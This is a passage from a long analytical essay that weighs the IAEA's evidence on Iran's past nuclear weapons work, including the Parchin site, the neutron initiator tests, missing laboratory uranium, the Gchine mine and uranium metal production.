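What Danilenko taught in Iran is harder to establish. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thought the diamond story made little sense because Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi had hired him. Shahmoradi headed the Physics Research Centre, from which the AMAD Plan later grew. Albright also told RFE/RL that an instrument in the 2003 experiment matched one Danilenko had described in a research paper more than a decade earlier.

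The hiring is the stronger point. A published paper is available to anyone, so Iranian engineers could have copied the instrument without its author's help, and so could a forger who wanted to make a document look convincing. Porter disputed the authenticity of the document describing the experiment in Common Dreams' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014), and pointed out that Danilenko had co-written a professional paper on the monitoring technique. (Porter dates his lectures in Iran to between 2000 and 2005. If that were right, it would weaken the defense, because it would put him in contact with Iran around the time of the experiment.)

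Danilenko told the IAEA that he had not helped Iran build nuclear weapons, but according to Gorwitz he admitted that he could not exclude other uses of what he had taught. He may have been sincere. Like a detonator, a lecture on explosion physics is dual-use, and the lecturer does not control what the audience does with it. Gorwitz acknowledges that open sources do not show how much Danilenko passed on.

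The agency also became more cautious. In 2011 it said it had "strong indications" that the expert's work had assisted Iran's own work. In 2015 it wrote only that, according to the information it had in 2011, Iran "could have benefitted" from him.

### Cameras and switches

The high-speed switches that Iran allegedly tried to buy can fire detonators. Iran admitted inquiring about a camera but denied that a company named by the agency had tried to acquire the switches. The agency had no information about weapons-relevant purchasing attempts after 2007.

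The agency also had allegations that private companies had hidden the real purpose of purchases for the AMAD Plan. One of them, Kimia Maadan, was said to have been a cover company for the Plan's chemical engineering while also helping Iran's civilian Atomic Energy Organization with its purchasing. Iran had a civilian reason to hide the customer too, because sanctions made it difficult for the Organization to buy sensitive goods. Iran used unconnected companies to get around the sanctions, mainly for its fuel industry. Using a front company therefore shows that the buyer expected a refusal, but a civilian buyer under sanctions might also have expected one.

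### From "limited" to "growing" use

In 2011 the IAEA wrote that there were "limited civilian and conventional military applications" for detonators and firing equipment of this sort. In 2015 it acknowledged "a growing use" of the detonators for such purposes. That made possession of them weaker evidence of a weapons program, although they were still just as useful in a weapon.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 90 percent of countries with a weapons program develop such detonators, compared with 5 percent of countries without one. The detonators are then 18 times as likely if there is a program as if there isn't. An inspector who again starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and learns of the detonators gets:

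1/4 × 18 = 18/4

That is a probability of about 82 percent. Now suppose that drilling companies and arms makers take up the technology, until 45 percent of countries without a weapons program have it too. The detonators are now only twice as likely if there is a program:

1/4 × 2 = 2/4

The probability is now about 33 percent. The inspector learned the same fact about the country in both cases, and only the behavior of innocent countries differs.

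The relevant figure for Iran, however, is the level of civilian use when it did the work. If most of the growth came after 2003, it does little to make a 2002 project look more innocent, although it would matter a good deal for a country starting today. The agency did not say when the growth happened.

### Why the agency judged the items together

In 2011 the IAEA was concerned about the detonators "particularly in connection with" a possible multipoint initiation system. Safety, drilling, munitions and diamonds could each reasonably explain one item, but accepting all these explanations means believing that several unrelated projects happened to produce technologies that fit together in an implosion weapon. After hearing Iran's case on the detonators in 2014, Amano said the agency would have to combine all the outstanding issues in a system and assess "the system as a whole."

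Iran objected that this departed from the step-by-step approach in the Framework for Cooperation. The framework did provide for step-by-step work, but that does not mean the agency had to reach a final verdict at each step. The choice of method could easily decide the outcome, because inspectors who close each dual-use question as soon as they hear a plausible civilian purpose may close all of them without asking why the same country had all these interests at once.

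Iran's other, stronger objection was that nobody had authenticated the documents behind the allegations, and that without them there was no system to assess. A country with a large conventional arms industry might well want fast detonators, multipoint initiation, high-speed cameras and an explosives lecturer for its munitions. The combination therefore points to serious explosives research, but not necessarily to nuclear research. The details that favor a nuclear purpose are the hemispherical charge, its match with the planned missile payload and the common management under the AMAD Plan. The agency's evidence for these details came largely from member states, so the argument for a nuclear purpose depends on the reliability of that information.

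The combination is weaker still after 2003. Two member states told the agency that Iran had kept experimenting with a smaller version of the hemispherical system, but "in connection with non-nuclear applications." Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, suggested in Arms Control Wonk's *Detonation Chamber at Parchin* (2012) that Iran had kept its later work consistent with nanodiamond research so that it could resume weapons work if it decided to. He did not believe that Iran cared about nanodiamonds. His reading is plausible but hard to test, because a country that wanted nanodiamonds could run the same experiments as one keeping the weapons option open.

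## Explosive tests at Parchin and the neutron initiator

An implosion design that works in a computer model may still fail in practice, so a weapons team also tests it with real explosives and a substitute for the fissile core. Physicists call these tests hydrodynamic experiments, because metal under the pressure of the explosion flows like a liquid. In its annex, the IAEA (2011) called them "strong indicators of possible weapon development." It suspected that Iran had carried some out at Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometers southeast of Tehran. It also suspected Iran of developing a neutron initiator, the component that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. Both were harder for Iran to explain than the detonators, and both might have left uranium that inspectors could find.

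### The building that inspectors missed

In the early 2000s a member state told the agency that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly with nuclear material. Iran let inspectors visit the complex twice in 2005. The agency had chosen areas of interest from satellite images, but none of them included the building it later suspected, and the inspectors found nothing relevant.

Member states later reported that Iran had installed a large cylinder elsewhere in the complex in 2000, put up a building around it, and used the building until late 2003. They believed the cylinder was a chamber built to contain explosions. Satellite images were consistent with this account. Builders had also put up an earth bank, a common protection against blast, between this building and the next. The agency matched the cylinder to a chamber in publications by Danilenko, the explosives specialist who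 had worked in Iran.

A chamber contains the debris of an explosion. This is useful to a weapons team because it keeps uranium off the ground outside, and to a nanodiamond maker because the diamonds are in the debris. Iran had already said that Danilenko came to help with nanodiamonds, so it could have explained a chamber the same way. Instead, it told the agency in 2015 that the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. This shifted the dispute from the purpose of a chamber to whether the building had ever held one, which inspectors can test with samples.

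### Renovation and sampling

The IAEA asked for access to the building in February 2012. Its final assessment described satellite images from the following years that appeared to show workers covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and renewing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other buildings or structures nearby, then scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area. It is hard to think of an ordinary reason for a military complex to do all this just after inspectors had asked to visit.

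Iran let the agency in on September 20, 2015, more than three and a half years after the request. Amano and his head of safeguards found no chamber in the building, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

The agency found no explosive compounds in its samples, and none of the ingredients that long-term chemical storage would have left behind. It did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but judged that these were too few to indicate that nuclear material had been used there.

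The absence of chemical traces weakens Iran's claim that the building had always been a chemical store. The renovation might have removed older traces, but a store still in use should have left fresh residue on the new surfaces.

Iran also contested the satellite evidence in October 2015 with an aerial photograph of its own. The agency then acquired new images from several sources, which supported the presence of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. It concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but it did not conclude that Iran had carried out hydrodynamic experiments there. The images show a cylinder, but the agency's reasons for thinking it was an explosives chamber still came from member states and Danilenko's publications, so Kelley's doubts about the chamber were not unreasonable at the time.

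### Taleghan in the archive and since

The nuclear archive, which became public in 2018, gives the site's name as Taleghan. Its files indicate that Iran carried out far more explosive tests than outsiders had suspected, and that it tested a neutron initiator in a building called Taleghan 1.

Intelligence sources had told the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* much the same thing years before, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). One cited "solid evidence" for an initiator experiment at Parchin in 2003, led by two scientists who were attacked with bombs in Tehran in November 2010. The archive is consistent with that claim, but it does not independently confirm it if the intelligence agencies had already seen some of the same papers. In 2011, the IAEA had not connected the initiator to Parchin.

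Israel has attacked another building at the site, Taleghan 2, at least twice since 2024. Crissy (2026) reported in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* that by July 2026 Iran was repairing the building and strengthening its defenses, although Iran had promised to freeze its nuclear program during talks with Washington. Analysts had examined the satellite images for CNN, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery shows Iran continued rebuilding nuclear weapons facility* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* quotes the Institute for Science and International Security's finding that the work was advancing rapidly in mid-September.

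Extra blast protection is weak evidence of what Iran plans to do inside the building, since Israel has bombed it repeatedly and Iran would want to protect it whatever its purpose. The speed of the work suggests that the building matters to Iran, but inspectors cannot find out why. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency under a law of July 2, 2025.

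### What a neutron initiator does

A chain reaction needs free neutrons to start. In an implosion weapon, the initiator must supply them in the brief moment when the explosives have squeezed the core. The agency was concerned with a kind it calls an explosively driven neutron source, which gives off a burst of neutrons when the implosion crushes it.

Neutrons have many civilian uses, such as research and instrument calibration, but laboratories can get them from reusable equipment. Laboratories have almost no use for a source that needs an explosion to work and does not survive it. This kind of initiator is therefore about as close to a weapons-specific component as anything in the dispute.

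Iran did not propose another use for this type of neutron source. In September 2015 it told the agency that it had done no practical or theoretical work on such sources. It gave the agency material on neutron generation in general, and in October it showed inspectors the neutron equipment at a research institution. The visit established that Iranian scientists had ordinary reasons to study neutrons, which had not been in serious doubt.

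### The initiator evidence before 2025

In 2011 the agency had reports from two member states. One state said that Iran had worked on making capsules to hold a component containing nuclear material. The other said that Iran might have tested such components to see whether they produced neutrons. Someone had reportedly cleaned the test location afterward. The agency noted that the capsule matched the weapon design information that the clandestine supply network had allegedly given Iran. The match suggests a plausible origin for the design, but it is weaker evidence that the information is authentic, because the same network had sold a similar package to Libya, and several governments could have known what was in it.

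In 2015 the agency downgraded one of its signs that Iran had made such sources, and it gave no verdict on the initiator.

The evidence for later work was more doubtful. A member state told the agency that Iran began a four-year program around 2006 to validate the initiator's design. The claim reminded Kelley of the two-page paper that ElBaradei had rejected and that *The Times* of London published in December 2009. If the claim came from that paper, it has the same defects.

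The archive makes the 2009 paper somewhat more plausible, because a country that had tested initiators by 2003 might well plan to continue. It does not prove the paper is authentic, since a forger who knew of the earlier work could have invented the same plan. When the agency discussed the initiator again in 2025, it did not repeat the claim about a program from 2006.

### The uranium disc

In 2019 the IAEA found indications that Iran had possessed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, and that it had been drilled and processed. The agency later identified the location as Lavisan-Shian, the former site of the Physics Research Centre in Tehran. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, February 2025) reports that the drilling and processing happened at least twice, but does not say what the metal was for.

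The agency did so three months later in GOV/2025/25, a report of May 31, 2025, which it also issued in Chinese as *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025). It concluded that Iran had used the metal to make small explosively driven neutron sources for testing, built them into scaled-down implosion systems, and set these off on at least two occasions. The Jerusalem Post, quoting the English text, gives the dates as February 15 and July 3, 2003.

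The agency did not say where the explosions took place. Albright and colleagues claim that some occurred in the chamber at Parchin, which would connect the two parts of the case.

In 2015 the IAEA affirmed outright only one kind of weapons-specific work, computer modeling. By 2025 it had also affirmed work on hardware containing nuclear material. Member states had told the agency before 2011 that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of natural uranium metal available but had not used it. In 2025 the agency put the amount at about 10 kilograms, held at an institute on the Lavisan-Shian site in 2002 and 2003, and concluded that Iran had used some of it.

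Much of the evidence for this came from photographs, a video and presentation material that the agency had obtained. Iran called such material forged. The agency had one check that did not depend solely on the source of this material. In 2003, after admitting to experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, Iran had given the agency chemical analyses of uranium metal. The agency compared the results and methods of those analyses with those in the newer material and concluded that the metal at Lavisan-Shian came from the laboratory. A forger would have needed Iran's figures, or a very good guess at them, to fake that match.

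Inspectors looked for the disc at the laboratory in September 2020 and November 2021 but could not find it. They could not rule out that someone had melted it down and recast it as part of the declared stock.

### The missing uranium at the laboratory

The laboratory had secretly turned imported uranium into metal between 1995 and 2000. After Iran declared the experiments in 2003, the agency sealed the remaining metal and waste. But it could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste, so it had to rely on Iran's statement of the amount.

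Inspectors measured the material again in August 2011 and found 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms that Iran had declared, a gap of about 7 percent. In 2014 the agency reassessed the gap with a better technique and judged it to be within measurement uncertainty. The agency therefore treated the matter as harmless in its final assessment, but wrote that any nuclear material available to the AMAD Plan "would have been within the uncertainties" of the accounting. A few kilograms of metal could fall within those uncertainties, and an initiator test needs very little.

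In 2022 Iran decided to dissolve the waste at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. Uranium in solution is much easier to measure than uranium scattered through solid waste. The laboratory's uranium was recognizable because nearly all of it came from a single foreign supplier and contained a characteristic trace of the isotope uranium-236. The agency found that this trace was weaker in the tank than in the laboratory's material, which meant uranium from somewhere else had mixed with the laboratory's.

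A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this reveals a shortage. Suppose that Iran declares 100 kilograms of laboratory uranium, and that the tank afterward holds exactly 100 kilograms. The accounts seem to balance. But if the share of uranium-236 is only 90 percent of what it was in the laboratory's material, and the other uranium contains none, then the laboratory supplied only:

100 × 0.90 = 90 kilograms

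The other 10 kilograms came from elsewhere, and the laboratory's waste held 10 kilograms less than Iran had declared.

Iran answered that the tank had already contained an unknown quantity of uranium from earlier work, as often happened at the plant. That may well be true, but it does not help Iran, because it would mean that less of the uranium in the tank came from the laboratory.

Iran at first seemed to accept the result. It corrected its accounts for the conversion plant in February 2024. In May the agency told Iran the correction meant that uranium was missing from the laboratory's experiments and that measurement error could not explain it. Iran withdrew the corrected accounts in October. In November, according to the IAEA, Iran told the agency that the evaluation "is not correct."

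Iran argued in its formal reply to GOV/2025/25, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that nothing could be missing because the material had been under the IAEA's seal since 2003. But a seal shows only that nobody has opened a container since it was sealed, and the IAEA thinks the error was in what Iran declared before the material was sealed.

The IAEA published no figure for the final gap, but wrote that it was far outside measurement uncertainty and that Iran must have had more uranium metal than the roughly 10 kilograms at Lavisan-Shian. So the agency was wrong to be reassured in 2014, although it had used the best measurement then available. Some readers took "within measurement uncertainty" to mean that there was no loss, when it meant only that the agency could not detect one.

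### Four connected sites

The laboratory and Lavisan-Shian were part of a larger IAEA investigation. Since 2019 the agency had been asking about four places that Iran had never declared to it as nuclear sites. Its findings were as follows.

| Site | Use, in the agency's assessment | Iran cleared or altered it | Uranium in the agency's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Making test versions of the initiator, 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004 | No new sampling; the agency saw no value in it after the clearance |
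| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999 to 2003 | January to May 2004 | Processed natural uranium |
| Marivan | Explosive tests, 2003 | July 2019 to January 2021 | Depleted uranium |
| Turquzabad | Storing material and equipment, 2009 to 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium |

The "Marivan" site is near Abadeh in south-central Iran, not near the town of Marivan on the Iraqi border. This probably explains why the agency dropped the words "the region of" in 2015, a change Kelley had found suspicious. It also means Iran could truthfully deny an experiment in the region of Marivan.

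The agency found the site by matching the mountains in photographs it had obtained to those in satellite images, and inspectors confirmed the match on the ground in 2020. It concluded that Iran had carried out several explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems and at least one high-speed camera. Iran has always denied any hemispherical work. On April 15, 2003, Iran tested shielding for a neutron detector, using the same kind of housing it had developed at Lavisan-Shian. The agency believes Iran was preparing to measure the neutrons from an initiator in a later explosion, but does not know whether that explosion took place.

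Albright and colleagues interpret this as preparation for a "cold test," a trial of a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. The agency mentioned only initiators that might contain small amounts of nuclear material. Both readings are hard to reconcile with a conventional purpose, because conventional munitions give off no neutrons to measure.

Iran said the bunker at Marivan had sheltered a bomb disposal unit dealing with old ammunition. The agency did not find this credible, because people on a large open test range can stand farther away instead. Iran attributed the depleted uranium particles to mining by another country at the site in the 1960s and 1970s. The agency accepted this as a possible explanation and stopped investigating the particles in 2023, but it did not change its view of the explosive tests.

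Varamin mainly concerns how Iran obtained uranium, but its equipment is also relevant here. When Iran closed the plant, it sorted the contents into 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as essential. The agency believes the containers ended up at Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran. Iran said Varamin had produced sodium sulfate, an industrial chemical, until that stopped being profitable in 2004. The agency found nothing in its samples to support this. Iran replied that failing to find the chemical did not prove it had never been there, which is correct but does not explain the uranium.

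An allegation about Turquzabad first became public in September 2018. The agency could not confirm it at first, but from November it saw scraping and landscaping on satellite images. In February 2019 its inspectors took samples and found several kinds of processed uranium. After the dissolution at Isfahan in 2022, the agency made a further comparison and found that some of the natural uranium had the same isotopic signature as the laboratory's. The agency also believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown location.

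The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It had no credible indications that such a program was continuing.

### Iran's objections

Iran objected mainly to the source. Its mission wrote that the main assessments were "entirely derived from the unsubstantiated documents and baseless claims" of Israel, which had every reason to harm Iran. It also complained that the agency had raised the neutron sources and the uranium metal for the first time, without discussing them with Iran.

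The complaint about discussion is only partly fair. The agency had asked about initiators in 2015, when Iran denied any work on them, and had sent Iran its assessment of the metal disc in January 2022. But Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA wrote that it had received nothing about the match between particles at Turquzabad and the laboratory. The agency conceded in a footnote that Iran had learned of the match only recently and might need more time to respond.

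Iran also pointed out that the IAEA no longer regarded Lavisan-Shian and Marivan as outstanding issues, and treated both matters as closed. The agency had dropped Lavisan-Shian because Iran was not answering its questions and the site no longer existed, so more effort was unlikely to produce anything. It therefore insisted that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved." The phrase is still unfortunate, because a state that demolishes a site and stops answering questions can get the same label as one that has explained itself.

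Iran gave a different explanation for each site clearance. It said that the city of Tehran needed Lavisan-Shian for a road, a building at Varamin was changing use, a tenant had tidied up Turquzabad before handing it back, and scrap collectors had torn down an abandoned building at Marivan. Each explanation is possible, but taken together with the work at Parchin, they require a good deal of coincidence, especially since the demolition at Marivan began right after the agency had told Iran about its results from Turquzabad.

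### How much a uranium particle can prove

Iran's last explanation for the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad was sabotage. On May 28, 2025, it presented official papers, media reports and printouts of two emails to the agency and said they exposed a network of Iranians and foreigners who might have planted the uranium. The agency asked why the security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded nothing. Iran said it had installed them only after the site became public, but the agency had photographs, some from Iranian media, that showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that such photographs existed.

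The match with the laboratory's uranium makes it much harder to believe that someone planted the particles, though planting is easy in principle because a sample contains very little material. The laboratory's uranium had been under the agency's seal since 2003, and inspectors took their samples at Turquzabad in 2019, three years before the agency obtained comparison samples from the dissolution at Isfahan. A saboteur would have needed uranium from the same foreign supply, or uranium that left the laboratory before the agency applied its seals. The second possibility would still mean that there was undeclared uranium outside the laboratory.

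The particles are strong evidence that Iran kept undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, but they are not evidence of an initiator. A particle can show its enrichment and sometimes its origin, but natural uranium from a civilian fuel experiment may look the same as natural uranium from a weapons experiment in the same laboratory. The agency's conclusion about purpose depends on the photographs, documents and detector housings, much of which Iran attributes to Israel. The physical evidence makes that material more believable because it confirms that metal was missing, which the documents alone could not establish.

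Finding no uranium proves even less than finding it. Inspectors reached Parchin after years of renovation, and a clean result would have been consistent with a chemical store, tests that used no uranium, or a thorough cleaning. The two uranium particles they found did little to change that. An investigator who treated uranium as the test of weapons work would have had to clear Parchin in 2015, and could not have assessed the tests at Marivan that used no uranium.

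Some of the particles at Turquzabad are low-enriched uranium, in a few cases enriched to as much as 18 percent. Nothing that the agency believes took place at Varamin would have produced them, and it has no assessment of where they came from. Iran wrote that it had "no clue" either, apart from possible sabotage.

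## Uranium metal and the Gchine mine

Most steps in producing uranium are the same in civilian and military programs. Miners dig up ore, a mill extracts a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into the gas that centrifuges enrich. A weapon also requires turning the uranium into metal for its core, but some reactor fuels pass through a metal stage too. The IAEA could check whether Iran's detonators suited the drilling or safety work they were supposedly for. It could not judge the purpose of a uranium mine this way, so it had to ask who owned the mine and why Iran had kept quiet about it.

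### The unannounced mine

The Gchine mine is in southern Iran, near the port of Bandar Abbas, and has its own mill. Iran declared both to the IAEA in the spring of 2004. Inspectors visited that July and confirmed that the work was at the stage Iran had described.

Iran had been much more open about its other uranium mine, Saghand, which it had discussed publicly since the mid-1990s even though the mine was years from opening. Gchine was closer to production, and a temporary plant there had already made several hundred kilograms of yellowcake. But Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Anatomy of Iran’s Deception and How Iran Benefited*, found no uranium entry for Gchine in the 2001 and 2003 editions of the international register of uranium mines. An Iranian geological database listed the location only as a quarry for building stone.

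Iran did not break any safeguards rule by keeping quiet about Gchine, because its basic agreement did not require it to declare mines. But leaving Gchine out of its November 2003 account of its nuclear activities conflicted with the promise of full disclosure it had made the month before. The secrecy is evidence of a military purpose only if Iran would have treated a civilian mine differently, and Saghand, which Iran regarded as civilian, provides a comparison.

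### The contractor

By 2005, a US State Department official and a European diplomat said that Iran's military, or a body linked to it, might have started work at Gchine to get its own source of uranium. The diplomat cautioned that "politics" might explain Iran's choice between its mining sites, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005). The IAEA was suspicious of the plant's builder, Kimia Maadan, and wondered how a new company with little experience of ore processing had built a complete plant so quickly.

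Iran answered in early 2008 that the civilian Atomic Energy Organization had always been responsible for Gchine. *Gchine Coverup* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) describes Iran's account in detail. According to that account, the idea dated from the state plan for 1993 to 1998, but there was not enough money for two mines. The next plan provided funds, and the project was approved on August 25, 1999. Iran also said that Kimia Maadan drew its core staff from the Organization's ore-processing center and never had another project. The company ran into financial trouble and stopped work in June 2003, when its three-year contract ended, and the center took over again.

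Iran's explanation answered the agency's question well, because experienced staff from the national ore center would explain how a new company could build a mill quickly. Iran supported it with documents, including company records, which the agency found consistent with what it already knew. The agency accepted Iran's account of the ownership largely on the basis of these documents and considered the question "no longer outstanding at this stage," though it kept looking for corroboration.

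### The green salt project

Green salt is a uranium compound formed partway between yellowcake and centrifuge gas, and a plant can turn it into either the gas or metal. The alleged studies documentation described an Iranian project to make green salt at a location the IAEA did not know. The project's staff practiced with substitute materials to avoid contaminating the workplace. According to the IAEA's information, they had made little progress when the AMAD Plan stopped in late 2003.

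The chemistry of the green salt project was not specific to weapons, and Iran's declared program included the same kind of conversion. The IAEA inferred a weapons purpose from the project's place in the AMAD Plan. In its 2011 annex, the agency identified green salt as Project 5.13, part of the plan's uranium supply, and so connected it to the planned warhead.

Iran called the Gchine mill Project 5/15, a number that seems to belong to the same series. Iran gave the agency that number itself, so it cannot dismiss the number as forged. The resemblance is still weak evidence, because civilian organizations also number their projects, and a forger who knew the mill's number could have invented others to match.

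The green salt process is the one that the agency judged in 2015 to be flawed and inferior to Iran's declared one. If the documents are genuine, this counts somewhat against a civilian purpose, because the Atomic Energy Organization had little reason to pay for a second, poorer process. (A contractor hoping for business might also have drafted a bad proposal.)

The agency also concluded that Gchine could not have produced a substantial amount of uranium before 2006, and that the activities there were consistent with Iran's declarations. The AMAD Plan had ended by 2006, so the mine supplied it with little or no uranium. The dispute is about what Iran built the mine for.

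### The handover

The nuclear archive contains more direct evidence about who owned the mine. One document is a slide presentation about the ore plant, with a picture of Gchine and the names of the AMAD Plan and a Ministry of Defense institute on its title page. Another records decisions by senior officials on transferring the mine to the Atomic Energy Organization. The officials were acting on a decision of the Supreme National Security Council, which Rouhani then led.

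According to this record, the handover began on March 18, 2003. The Organization was to declare Gchine to the IAEA as a mine under its own supervision. With the agency's inspections in mind, it was also to decide by April 8, 2004, whether to use one of its affiliated companies or Kimia Maadan as the contractor. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) also concludes from archive documents that the Ministry of Defense built the mine and first operated it.

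If the record is genuine, Iran made a false statement when it told the IAEA that the Organization had always been in charge of the mine. The transfer itself is less of a problem, because a government can have good reasons for giving a military mine to its civilian agency, and doing so openly might have reassured inspectors.

Albright and Burkhard also found a company record that someone had altered by handwriting later dates above the typed ones. According to the typed text, a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz dissolved on December 22, 2001, and the official notice followed on February 7, 2002. The handwritten date for the notice, June 8, 2003, was the one Iran had given the IAEA for Kimia Maadan's closure.

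The two researchers checked the dates against Iran's official newspaper, which numbers its legal announcements. The notice for Kimia Maadan Natanz was number 40,479. Number 40,478 was dated February 7, 2002, while two announcements from June 8, 2003 were numbered around 9,100. The typed date is therefore very probably the original.

The purpose of the alteration is less clear. Albright and Burkhard had not seen the version Iran gave the IAEA, and they consider it likely, but not certain, that the two names refer to the same company. One difficulty is that officials were still considering Kimia Maadan as a contractor for 2004, two years after the typed date of dissolution. There may have been several companies with similar names, or the officials may have needed the company only on paper, which would explain why somebody wanted its closing date to appear later.

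Some older evidence also suggests a military interest in uranium. The IAEA obtained telexes from the early 1990s in which the Physics Research Centre, the AMAD Plan's predecessor, sought equipment for finding and analyzing uranium ore. One inquiry used Sharif University's name but gave the center's fax number for replies. Most of the telexes concerned geological surveys, so they show that a military body was looking for uranium but not that it chose Gchine.

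Albright and colleagues write that the agency's safeguards staff had privately concluded that Gchine began as a military project, but that the evidence was too weak for the agency to take a firm public position. Heinonen, who was in charge of that staff in 2008, was in a position to know. The agency's questions about the company's age, experience, staff and client were sensible, but a state can falsify such details much more easily than it can disguise a mill. Inspectors who visited Gchine after the transfer would have found a civilian operator whether or not the project began as a military one.

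### The mine's size

Albright and colleagues also argue from scale. Gchine's mill was designed to produce 21 tonnes of uranium a year, and they estimate that refueling the power reactor at Bushehr takes about 250 tonnes:

21/250 = 8.4 percent

At that rate, Gchine would need about twelve years to supply one refueling, but by one estimate it could have produced enough uranium for the AMAD Plan's five warheads in three or four years.

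Gchine's small size is consistent with a weapons program but is weak evidence of one, because Saghand, an openly civilian mine, was also far too small to supply the Bushehr reactor. The IAEA (2004) gave Saghand's planned capacity as 50 tonnes a year, a fifth of what Bushehr needs, and Albright and colleagues accept that Saghand was probably a civilian project. The archive's evidence on Gchine's ownership is stronger, if the archive is genuine.

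### The uranium metal document

In 1987 the clandestine supply network made Iran a handwritten, one-page offer that mentioned equipment for casting uranium. Iran showed this page to the IAEA in January 2005. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), Iran gave the agency access to more of the network's papers later that year. Most of these papers dealt with centrifuges, but fifteen pages described how to turn uranium into metal and form it into hemispheres.

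Uranium metal has both civilian and weapons uses, but hemispheres of enriched uranium are hard to explain as anything except the core of a weapon. The IAEA knew that the document on making them belonged to a larger package containing parts of a weapon design. Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical copy of the document.

Iran said that the network had included the fifteen pages on its own initiative and that the Atomic Energy Organization had not asked for them. It also said that it never received the casting equipment. The claim about the pages is believable, since the network had made Iraq an unsolicited offer of weapons information in 1990. But the pages could still have been useful to Iran, and its statement about the Organization does not cover what military bodies did with them afterward.

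A member of the network told the agency in 2007 that Iran had received weapon design information. The agency worried that the information might be more advanced than the package the network had supplied to Libya.

In 2015 the agency found that it could trace no activity in Iran directly to the network's papers, but engineers who learned from the document and then developed their own methods might leave nothing that inspectors could trace to it. In September 2015 Iran told the agency that it had done no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices, but refused to discuss similar work for other purposes. The agency therefore could not check whether an ordinary metals project could account for the preparatory work that a member state had reported.

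The archive later filled part of this gap. *Shahid Mahallati* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) describes a workshop near Tehran that the AMAD Plan set up to develop uranium metalwork for weapons. The workshop's existence would contradict Iran's denial but not the agency's finding, because its staff may never have used the network's instructions.

### Metal for reactor fuel

Uranium metal came up again in January 2021, this time over work that Iran had announced. According to the IAEA's *Iran Announces Plans to Produce Uranium Metal* (2021), Iran had said two years earlier that it wanted to design a better fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, and it included the plan in information it sent to the agency in May 2019. In December 2020 Iran told the agency that it would begin research on producing uranium metal at a fuel plant in Isfahan. The metal would be an intermediate product in making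 uranium silicide, the material for the new fuel (IAEA, 2021).

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3 (2021), replied on January 16 that Iran had "no credible civilian use for uranium metal." Taken literally, this goes too far, because Janes, a defense publisher, describes the metal as an intermediate product in making reactor fuel plates. The governments had a better argument that Iran did not need the metal, since it had another way to fuel the reactor. In 2011 Iran was installing equipment to make the reactor's fuel, and inspectors had checked test plates made with uranium oxide. Wanting a better fuel is reasonable, but it is a weaker reason than need for learning to make a material that weapons also require.

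The same day, Iran's atomic organization said in IRNA's *AEOI Issues Statement in Response to E3* (2021) that the new fuel and a planned uranium metal factory were "two quite different matters." If the two projects were separate, the fuel explained the laboratory work but not the factory, for which the statement gave no civilian use. Parliament had ordered the factory in a law whose title mentioned the lifting of sanctions, which suggests that Iran wanted the factory at least partly for bargaining.

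Iran did produce uranium metal. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA reports Iranian progress on uranium metal*, inspectors verified 200 grams in August 2021, enriched to as much as 20 percent. Janes thought that a small amount posed no immediate weapons risk but that the knowledge Iran had gained was a significant concern. Iran's engineers would still know how to make the metal even if Iran gave it up. The 2015 nuclear deal had avoided the argument about purpose by banning both production and research for 15 years.

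### Enrichment to 60 percent

Iran and the three European governments had much the same argument over enrichment to 60 percent, which Iran began in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant. Iran said it would use the material to make medical isotopes. The Europeans answered that Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium enriched to that level. The stated use was again a real one, because isotope producers in other countries had long used highly enriched uranium.

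The amount of uranium Iran enriched to 60 percent is harder to explain. Janes reported that by August 2021 Iran had added 153 centrifuges to the 164 already dedicated to this enrichment. Isotope production needs little uranium, and Iran used only a small part of its 60 percent material for it. Iran kept nearly all the rest as gas, which centrifuges could enrich further.

Scale is stronger evidence of a military purpose for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium than for the Gchine mine. Iran produced far more of this uranium than its stated purpose required, whereas the mine was simply too small to fuel a power reactor. But the surplus does not show that Iran had decided to build a weapon, because a government that wanted leverage in negotiations, or the option of building a weapon later, would have built up the same stock.

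## Computer models and the missile payload studies

Two parts of the case against Iran, the computer modeling of a nuclear device and Project 111, consist largely of work on computers and paper, which leaves almost no physical trace. Project 111 was the AMAD Plan's effort to fit a new payload into the Shahab 3 missile. For both, the IAEA had to judge documents, most of which came from other governments.

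### Shared methods

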